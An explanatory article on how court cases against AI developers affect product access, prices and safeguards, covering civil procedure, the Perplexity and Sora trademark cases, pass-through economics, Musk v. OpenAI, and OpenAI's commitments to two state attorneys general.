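# How court rulings on AI companies can change product access, pricing and safeguards

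## How a lawsuit can change a product

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the past few years, newspapers, authors, bereaved families, state governments and one of OpenAI's founders have sued such companies, and Anthropic has sued the US government over limits on military use of its models. Some plaintiffs want money, while others want a feature removed, a different body in charge of the company, or new safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as an age check or a test before release.

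A court that grants a remedy against an AI company can change which AI products people can use, what they pay and how well the products protect them. In the United States, though, these changes rarely come from a final judgment. More often, companies change their products when they settle, while a case is pending, or before anyone sues.

### The stages of a civil case

A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged wrong and the relief the plaintiff wants. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public guide, lists three main forms of relief: a declaration of the parties' rights, an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), and money. The money is usually damages, which compensate the plaintiff or punish the defendant, but it can also be disgorgement, where the defendant hands over what it wrongfully gained, regardless of how much the plaintiff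 lost. Lawyers call whatever the winner gets the remedy. A complaint does not legally require a company to change its product, but it is public, and the company may decide to fix the feature it describes.

The defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss the case, usually by arguing that the claim has no basis in law or that the plaintiff lacks standing, the legal right to bring it. In federal court, standing requires a connection to the matter and a harm from it. If the judge dismisses the case, most of the pressure to change the product ends. Otherwise, the company faces a long and expensive case and has more reason to settle.

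The next stage is discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, during which a court can already change how a product works. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations marked for deletion. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans that the company now had to keep them indefinitely. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides had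 negotiated, ended this duty on September 26, 2025.

Trial is a long way off at this point. The U.S. Courts' *National Judicial Caseload Profile* puts the median wait from filing to a civil trial at between 26 and 35 months in six recent years, long enough for a developer to replace a model several times. A plaintiff who cannot wait can ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the court is still deciding the case. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

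- the plaintiff is likely to win the case;
- the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm (roughly, harm that money cannot make good later) without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors the plaintiff;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts in *Winter* had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. A plaintiff in an AI safety suit who fears future misuse of a model therefore has to show that the harm is likely.

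*Winter* also shows how much a court order can change during a case. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over sonar training off southern California. The trial judge banned sonar from the exercises, but the appeals court suspended the ban and then told the judge to narrow it. The judge then allowed sonar under six conditions. The Navy challenged two of them, and the Supreme Court struck those two down. The four unchallenged conditions stood, so the plaintiffs still got some limits on the training despite losing in the Supreme Court.

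In an emergency, a judge can act faster with a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days and can be issued without notifying the other side.

Few cases reach trial. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* counts 407,379 federal civil cases that closed in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial. The share was 4.3% in 1990. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

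A plaintiff who wins may ask for a permanent injunction, and the test for that comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose text WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes. The plaintiff must show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other ordinary legal remedies are inadequate to compensate for it;
- an injunction is warranted, given the hardships on both sides;
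- the injunction would not disserve the public interest.

When a judge considers a permanent injunction, likelihood of success is no longer a factor because the plaintiff has already won. The appeals court in *eBay* had treated an injunction as the near-automatic result of winning a patent case. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and noted that it had long rejected the same approach in copyright cases. An author who proves that a developer unlawfully copied a book therefore has no automatic right to have the model withdrawn, and the judge may decide that money is enough.

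The losing side can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order in the meantime. If the court grants one, the public may never notice the ruling. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The judge delayed the order for seven days. On March 16, the day before the ban was due to start, the appeals court stayed it, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4, so the ban never took effect.

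The appeal ruling did not end the case, because an appeal of this kind concerns the plaintiff's chances of success. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claims under two computer-crime laws. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

### Whom an order binds, and where

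Under Federal Rule 65, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. For example, an order requiring OpenAI to add an age check would not require Google to add one.

Plaintiffs also face limits on the relief they can win. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over orders against federal officials, the Supreme Court held that injunctions protecting everyone, whether or not they had sued, "likely exceed" the powers of federal courts (*Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, edited by Hasen, 2025). Relief should be complete for the plaintiffs and need go no further. But Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction* points out that complete relief sometimes helps other people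 too, as when a court orders a nuisance to stop. This is often true of software. If a court makes a company rename a button, the company will probably rename it for every user.

Whether a lawsuit changes a product for all users or only some depends on how easily the company can tell them apart. OpenAI's duty to keep deleted chats never covered Enterprise, which the judge excluded, or Edu, which OpenAI treated the same way. A later agreement let the company stop holding older conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These exceptions were possible because OpenAI could sort its data by product and region.

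Location matters most when the plaintiff is a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue over harm to consumers there. A company that loses can build a separate version for that state, which leaves everyone else with the old product, or change the product everywhere. Changing it everywhere is often cheaper, and then a ruling in one state in effect sets a national rule.

A court's reasoning can influence companies that its order does not bind. The Perplexity decision depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant ran in the browser on the user's own machine, and the court held that the user was the one gaining access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's client alert, concluded that other makers of AI agents should avoid direct connections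 between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. No court has ordered those companies to do this, but some may well build their products that way.

### Six channels

A lawsuit can change a company's conduct by six routes, or channels. One case can use several of them at once.

- Order: the court dictates conduct. In February 2026 a judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora while a trademark suit went on, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).
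- Cost: the company pays damages, royalties or legal bills. Anthropic's settlement with book authors is an example.
- Control: the case affects who runs the company and for what purpose, which was the issue in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.
- Bargain: the company changes its conduct as part of a settlement or a promise. Sometimes the court enters the settlement as its own order and can enforce it, and the result is a consent decree. OpenAI's agreement with the newspapers over deleted chats was a small bargain of this kind.
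- Disclosure: evidence becomes public and other people act on it. An internal email about a known danger, read out at trial, might lead customers or legislators to demand a safeguard.
- Anticipation: the company, its rivals or its investors act before a ruling, or go beyond what it requires. Agent makers who follow Wilson Sonsini's advice would be doing this.

These channels affect one another. The threat of an injunction can raise the price of a settlement even if no judge ever issues one. In his *eBay* concurrence, Justice Kennedy warned that some firms use this threat "as a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees" for licenses.

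Lawsuits make less information public than people might expect. Evidence that the parties exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record, and settlement terms often stay private. A company that settles early may be paying partly to keep information from becoming public.

### One-off payments and charges per user

A company that pays a billion dollars in a lawsuit often doesn't pass the cost on to its customers, at least not soon.

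Suppose one company sells an AI subscription. At a monthly price of *p* dollars it has 40 − *p* million subscribers, and each subscriber costs it $4 a month to serve. (The numbers are invented.) Its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

(*p* − 4) × (40 − *p*).

The best price is $22, which gives 18 million subscribers and a profit of $324 million. Now a court orders the company to pay $500 million for something it did in the past. The payment is the same whether the company charges $21, $22 or $23, so $22 is still the best price and the shareholders bear the loss.

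Suppose the court instead imposes a royalty of $2 per subscriber per month. This raises the cost of serving a subscriber to $6 and the most profitable price to $23, so the company passes on half of the royalty. Economists call that share the pass-through, and they call costs that grow with output, like this royalty, marginal costs.

The one-half figure depends on assuming a single seller and a straight-line demand curve. In *Cost pass-through* (2014), Williams, Durand and colleagues reviewed the research for the UK's Office of Fair Trading and found that pass-through rates can vary widely and even exceed 100%. They also found that a firm usually passes on a smaller share of a cost that only it bears than of one its whole industry bears, because rivals that don't bear the cost have no reason to raise their prices. So a royalty that one developer owes to one plaintiff should raise prices less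 than a license fee that every developer must pay.

The 1997 tobacco deal shows how far a per-sale charge can shift the burden of a settlement onto customers. The largest US cigarette companies agreed to settle claims by states and smokers through payments that worked like a tax on cigarettes. Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Tobacco Deal*, estimated that the deal would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profits while raising about $13 billion a year for government. Smokers would have paid most of that money because they cut back little when prices rise. On the usual estimates, a 10% price increase reduces sales by about 4%. Congress never passed the legislation the deal needed, but the states and the companies reached a smaller agreement in November 1998. Viscusi and Hersch found that the payments under that agreement also largely amounted to an excise tax.

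One-off payments usually don't affect prices, but there are exceptions. European Commission guidance, quoted by Compass Lexecon (2022), says fixed costs are less likely to be passed on to customers "at least" in the short run, so they may still affect prices later.

A company short of money is an exception. The example assumed that the company already charged its most profitable price, but young technology companies often charge less to win users, and investors cover the gap. If a large payment uses up that money and no one will lend more, the company may have to raise prices, shrink its free version or spend less on safety testing.

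A lawsuit can also raise prices by driving out rivals, because a payment that a large company can afford may put a small competitor out of business, and the survivors can then charge more. Prices can also rise if competition weakens without anyone leaving the market. The 1998 tobacco agreement imposed heavy escrow deposits on manufacturers that did not join, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that it let the big companies raise prices by about $2 a carton beyond what taxes and settlement payments had added. I would treat that figure with caution. Viscusi and Hersch saw no evident shift in industry concentration, and much of the companies' extra marketing money went into discounts, so smokers may have paid less than list prices suggest.

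Subscription prices tend to sit at round numbers, so a company may hold a $20 plan at $20 through several small cost increases and then jump to $25. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves that, in a general model, such price points do not change expected pass-through, the average share of a cost change that reaches the price. A price that has not moved a few months after a ruling is therefore weak evidence that the company will never pass the cost on to customers. The company may also have tightened usage limits instead of raising the price.

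### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to separate what a lawsuit did from what merely happened around the same time:

1. What could the court order?
2. What did it order?
3. What then changed in the product, its price or its safeguards?
4. What else could explain the change?

Cameo, a service that sells personalized celebrity videos, sued OpenAI in October 2025 over the name of a Sora feature. The court barred the name, first with a temporary restraining order and then with the February injunction. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters" after the restraining order. The order is the best explanation for the change, which followed it and did what it required.

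OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, a month after the injunction. The injunction gave it little new reason to close the whole service, because it had already changed the disputed name. The shutdown did affect the lawsuit, though. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the appeals court it was dropping its appeal because it had closed Sora.

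## Musk v. OpenAI: a challenge to who controls the company

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business. He asked for orders that would have removed OpenAI's chief executive, undone its ownership structure and put future product releases under a judge's supervision. OpenAI won on May 18, 2026, because Musk had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises.

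### From charity to company

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in federal court in Oakland, California. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) set out a history that the two sides largely agreed on.

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they thought someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work. They promised that the technology would benefit the public and that nobody would run the organization for private gain. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, mostly through quarterly payments of $5 million and office rent.

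By 2017 the founders feared that donations would never pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned toward adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". That September he told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" and Brockman gave a similar assurance. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying toward the rent until September 2020.

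In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, but OpenAI moved all of its employees and nearly all of its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and its rights to sell OpenAI's technology grew over that period. The 2019 deal gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

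### Two complaints and the Microsoft license

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024 (Dworetzky, 2026). He asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had said that its license to Microsoft did not cover AGI, so the finding would have put GPT-4 outside the license. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before a judge ruled on the request, and sued again in federal court on August 5.

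By November 2024 the federal suit contained 26 claims. Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined as a plaintiff, and he had added Microsoft as a defendant. Several claims concerned competition, including an allegation that OpenAI had told its investors not to fund rivals. In April 2025 the judge split the case in two and left the competition claims for a later phase. The first phase centered on Musk's donations.

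### The charitable-trust claim

A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property for a charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to that purpose. A gift to a charity's general funds does not create one, but a gift to a hospital for medical research can. If it does, the hospital may not spend the money on a parking garage.

Musk said he donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning it would share its technology for others to use. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no trust to enforce and that Musk had no standing to enforce one.

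The standing argument had some precedent in California. Only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over an endowed professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles had allegedly failed to fill properly.

Musk relied on California charitable trust law when he asked for changes to OpenAI's structure and leadership. That law lets a plaintiff with standing ask a court to "enjoin" or "correct" the breach of a charitable trust. Much depended on whether there was a trust, because a donor who proves a broken contract can usually expect money instead.

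### The refused injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company during the case. Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025, and gave her reasons in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

Musk had to show that he was likely to win, and on the trust claim the judge called that question "a toss-up". He had no contract or gift agreement, only emails. In some of them, Altman and Brockman reassured him about the nonprofit, but other evidence implied that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself.

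She was much more favorable to Musk on the other three parts of the test. If a trust existed, she wrote, an injunction would serve the public interest and the balance of hardships would favor him. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. (Donors to a charity get tax deductions, so taxpayers bear part of the cost.) She offered an early trial on the claim in the fall of 2025.

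Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets that February. The judge noted that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm, though she did not need to rely on it.

The order is easy to misread on standing, because she reached different answers on different claims:

- On the alleged investor boycott, Musk himself had no standing, since any harm fell on xAI.
- On the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shared directors, nobody had standing, because the people concerned had left their posts before Musk raised it.
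- On self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, California law lets only certain people sue, and former members are not among them.
- On the charitable trust, she found in a footnote that Musk's standing was sufficient, because he was the alleged settlor (the person who creates a trust).

The trust claim failed at this stage for lack of proof. OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes and approved it. Musk did not ask the court to block the revised version.

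### The decision to hold a trial

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. A judge can grant that only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about a fact that could affect the outcome. On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers found several such disputes and sent the case to trial.

The judge confirmed that a donor can sue to enforce a trust that the donor created. Musk gave much of his money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard that take legal ownership of a donation and then pass it to a charity. OpenAI also argued that he had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. She disagreed, partly because the funds had paid OpenAI on his advice. She wrote that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

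Whether Musk had attached conditions was a question for trial. The evidence included private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, around the time he and Altman were telling Musk they remained committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a kind of for-profit company with a social mission.) In another note he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The judge said the notes could suggest an intent to deceive. But they are private thoughts from one month, more than a year before OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

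Microsoft remained in the case on a claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties. In an early 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI also argued that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge left that question for trial too, because the answer depended on what Musk knew and when.

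### What Musk asked for

Goldman (2026) put the amount at stake in the lawsuit at $150 billion and Capital Brief reported more than $180 billion, but Musk's filings support neither figure.

On January 16, 2026, Musk filed a notice of the remedies he wanted. He sought disgorgement of $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits. The total is $78.8 billion to $134.5 billion. He also sought punitive damages but gave no amount.

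His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated OpenAI's part by multiplying three numbers:

value of the for-profit business × the nonprofit's share of it × the part of that share due to Musk's contributions.

Because disgorgement follows the defendant's gains, the result was about 1,700 to 2,900 times Musk's donations.

Three weeks before the trial, the request changed. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said that he wanted nothing for himself and would seek five orders:

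1. OpenAI must honor its founding commitments to safety-first development, open research and broad public benefit. The court would keep power over any product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected them.
2. Altman must leave the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman must leave their jobs at the for-profit.
3. Altman and Brockman must give the charity their equity and any other personal gains from the for-profit business.
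4. Others who gained at the charity's expense, including Microsoft, must return those gains to it.
5. OpenAI must undo the for-profit conversion and become a genuine public charity again.

The April notice did not specify an amount. On the eve of the trial, Fortune (2026) was still reporting up to $134 billion, now for OpenAI's charitable arm, so that is the best figure for the maximum Musk sought. Neither the notice nor the Fortune report included the request for a finding about GPT-4.

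In its court reply, OpenAI (2026) called the change a "legal ambush". It argued that Musk could not recover money on the nonprofit's behalf because the judge had already dismissed such claims. It also argued that California law lets only a director, a set number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. It said the supervision order would have a federal judge managing a company's business decisions indefinitely. As for the recapitalization, Musk's own nonprofit expert had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings.

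These are one side's arguments, and the case ended before the judge had to decide on a remedy. The objection to removing directors still looks strong to an outsider, because the California attorney general brought both of the cases Musk cited for that power.

### The trial and the time limit

Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit), and the claim against Microsoft.

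Musk told the jury on April 28 that "it is not okay to steal a charity," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers said he had quit when he did not get his way and had never given the $1 billion he promised.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous decision. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing.

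A time limit, or statute of limitations, stops people from suing over old events, when memories have faded and others have built on what happened. For claims like Musk's, the clock starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off dates:

| Claim | Cut-off date | How it fits the case |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2021 | Three years before the federal suit |
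| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2022 | Two years before the federal suit |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | November 14, 2021 | Three years before Musk added Microsoft |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment. OpenAI had told him little about the profit cap or about how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. OpenAI could point to the terms for the for-profit arm that Altman sent him in August 2018, a draft announcement in March 2019, and a September 2020 post in which Musk complained about Microsoft. The jurors gave no reasons, but the 2020 post is hard to reconcile with his claim that he discovered the change in 2023.

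The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Field, a reporter at The Verge, explained that the trust and enrichment claims were filed too late, and that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim.

### Two readings of the outcome

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said it would encourage people to loot charities. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the facts and the timeline had "long been clear". OpenAI had called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Its lead lawyer was "delighted" with the verdict.

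Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept its promises, or even that it made any binding ones. But "technicality" understates the finding, because the jurors had to conclude that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue years earlier. That contradicts his account that OpenAI hid its transformation from him.

His warning about charities also goes too far. Attorneys general can still act, and Gonzalez Rogers had accepted that a donor may sue. Her rulings do not bind other courts, but another donor could cite them. The lesson for donors to an AI nonprofit is to sue soon after the first sign of trouble, even if the change still looks small, which is a lot to ask of a private person. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly argues that it is difficult to rely on individuals to hold nonprofits to their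 purpose.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On June 15, 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that his legal team "has said it will appeal". Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict that an appeal would be hard, because the timing question was one of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won, the Ninth Circuit would probably only send the case back to Oakland for a decision on the merits, so any remedy would still be some way off.

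### What the orders might have done

No court granted any of these orders, so their effects are a matter of reasoning about events that did not happen.

#### A finding that GPT-4 was AGI

The finding sought in the first complaint would have affected customers quickly. Microsoft sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service and had built the model into its own products. Without a license, it would have had to stop offering GPT-4 or negotiate a new deal, and OpenAI could have asked for more money. If Microsoft had stopped, OpenAI would have been the only company selling GPT-4 to businesses and would have had less reason to keep the price down. Stronger successors would presumably also have counted as AGI, so the license would have covered almost no new models.

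OpenAI could have suffered too, because Microsoft supplied its computing power and might have offered worse terms.

The weakest part of the argument is the finding that GPT-4 was AGI. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. OpenAI had also said that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI. A judge would have needed a good reason to take that decision from the board at the request of Musk, who was not a party to the license.

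#### Court supervision of releases

Suppose the judge had ordered OpenAI to put safety first and kept the power to punish violations. If OpenAI then announced a new model, Musk could ask the judge to hold the company in contempt, arguing that it had not tested the model enough. OpenAI would have to defend its testing in court and might delay the release until the judge ruled. After one or two such disputes, it would probably test more, keep better records and release models later.

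This is the most direct way the lawsuit could have led to a safeguard, but it has two problems. One is vagueness, because Federal Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, and "safety-first" does not specify which tests a company must run. A judge with no technical staff would have had to fill in the details, perhaps with an outside monitor.

Safety and openness can also conflict. If OpenAI published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it could never take them back, and users could train the model to stop refusing requests. Publication would probably have lowered prices, since any company with enough computers could run the model and sell access. It would also have cut the revenue that pays for the next model. OpenAI's founding documents promised open source only "when applicable", so a judge could have read that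 promise narrowly.

#### Removing Altman and Brockman

The order would have removed two people but left the board to choose their replacements and set policy. The new leaders might have been more cautious or less, so the order's likely effect on releases and prices is unknown.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the turmoil, according to AI Law Wiki. A court order removing Altman would have been harder to reverse than a board vote, but employees could still have left and investors could have withheld money. Either would have slowed OpenAI's work, including its safety work.

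#### Disgorgement

Under the January request, the money would have gone to Musk. His expert said part of the nonprofit's economic interest would transfer to Musk. The sum he sought from OpenAI equals about 8% to 13% of the company at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A rival's founder would have gained a large financial stake in OpenAI, and the nonprofit would have had less to spend on charity.

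Under the April request, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others would have paid, and the nonprofit would have grown richer.

Both versions are one-off payments, so neither gives OpenAI much reason to change its prices. The risk is to future fundraising, because investors who had just watched a court take back Microsoft's gains would want better terms or stay away.

#### Undoing the for-profit structure

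Musk called this the most fundamental of his requests. Its effects depend on which earlier OpenAI the judge would have restored.

If OpenAI had gone back to the structure it had just before October 2025, users might have noticed very little. A nonprofit controlled the company then too, and that did not stop OpenAI from licensing GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, releasing ChatGPT and selling subscriptions.

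In his notice, Musk seems to go further and ask for a charity that operates as the 2015 founders intended. Such a charity could borrow, sell services and accept donations, but it could not sell shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and donors are unlikely to give anything close to that. The founders, including Musk, had seen this funding problem in 2017.

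Would a charity at least charge less? Take the invented AI company from the earlier pricing example, which has 40 − *p* million subscribers at a monthly price of *p* dollars and spends $4 a month to serve each one. A company that seeks profit charges $22. Suppose a charity wants as many users as possible but must also pay for research, which costs *F* million dollars a month. It picks the lowest price at which

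(*p* − 4) × (40 − *p*) = *F*.

| Research budget per month | Price | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | 36 million |
| $180 million | $10 | 30 million |
| $324 million | $22 | 18 million |
| More than $324 million | No price is enough | – |

The charity charges much less than the profit-seeking company when research costs little. Its price rises with research costs until the two companies charge the same, and beyond that point it needs outside money. Frontier developers spend heavily on research and computing, so a charity funded only by subscriptions might charge about as much as OpenAI, or more if investors currently subsidize OpenAI's price. It could also build weaker models or tighten usage limits.

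A full return to charity status would most likely have left OpenAI short of capital. It would then probably have released fewer or weaker models, mainly because it could afford less computing power. It is harder to say whether those models would have been safer. A charity has no shareholders pressing for growth, but a developer short of money may cut its testing. The order would not have bound Google or Anthropic, so many customers would have moved to their models, with whatever safeguards those had.

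### After the verdict

OpenAI's finances were strong both before and after the verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that plans for a very large share offering remained on track. Tom's Hardware said that OpenAI had been preparing for a possible offering in the last quarter of 2026, although analysts at the data firm PitchBook thought it could be delayed until 2027.

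The verdict helped OpenAI by removing a serious legal threat, but it doesn't explain the company's ability to raise money. Investors had put in the $122 billion two months earlier, when Musk's case was about to go before a jury. They may have expected him to lose, as most legal analysts quoted in the press did.

The case did make a lot of information public, including Brockman's notes, Microsoft's emails and Musk's admission that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* concluded that the trial appeared to have hurt the public image of OpenAI and its top executives.

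By February 2026, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright were demanding Brockman's journal, excerpts of which had come out in Musk's case. OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Musk lost, but his lawsuit revealed evidence that other plaintiffs could then request, which is an example of the disclosure channel.

The verdict required nothing of OpenAI, and nothing links it to a change in the company's prices, releases or safety policies. If the lawsuit influenced OpenAI's conduct, it more likely did so in 2025, while the company was still revising its restructuring plan. In March, a federal judge wrote that the conversion could cause irreparable harm if a trust existed, and the version that closed in October kept the nonprofit in control. Pressure from the two attorneys general better explains the change, because they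 had to approve the deal and negotiated its terms directly with OpenAI, though the timing is also consistent with OpenAI acting in anticipation of a ruling.

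## OpenAI's promises to the Delaware and California attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI accepted 20 conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, several of them about safety. Neither state had sued, but both could have gone to court over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI needed to finish the restructuring, so the two sides negotiated. OpenAI has kept the promises that are easy to check. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the ones that matter most to safety, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

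### Why two states had authority

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors misuse its assets, so US states rely mainly on the attorney general to do so. OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so in theory Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented everyone.

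California's authority came from OpenAI's presence there. The state's agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), cites a law under which the attorney general supervises charitable assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

Private citizens have much less power than the attorneys general. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which would have let Musk sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

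### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control of the business and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

The attorneys general supervise charities, so they would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business once the charity lost control of it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the plan, made this point.

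Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also investigated, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI said on May 5 that it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

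The Delaware announcement credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the reversal. This is plausible because OpenAI had a lot to lose from a delay. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* notes that part of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on a restructuring. A state lawsuit could have held up the deal for years even if OpenAI won.

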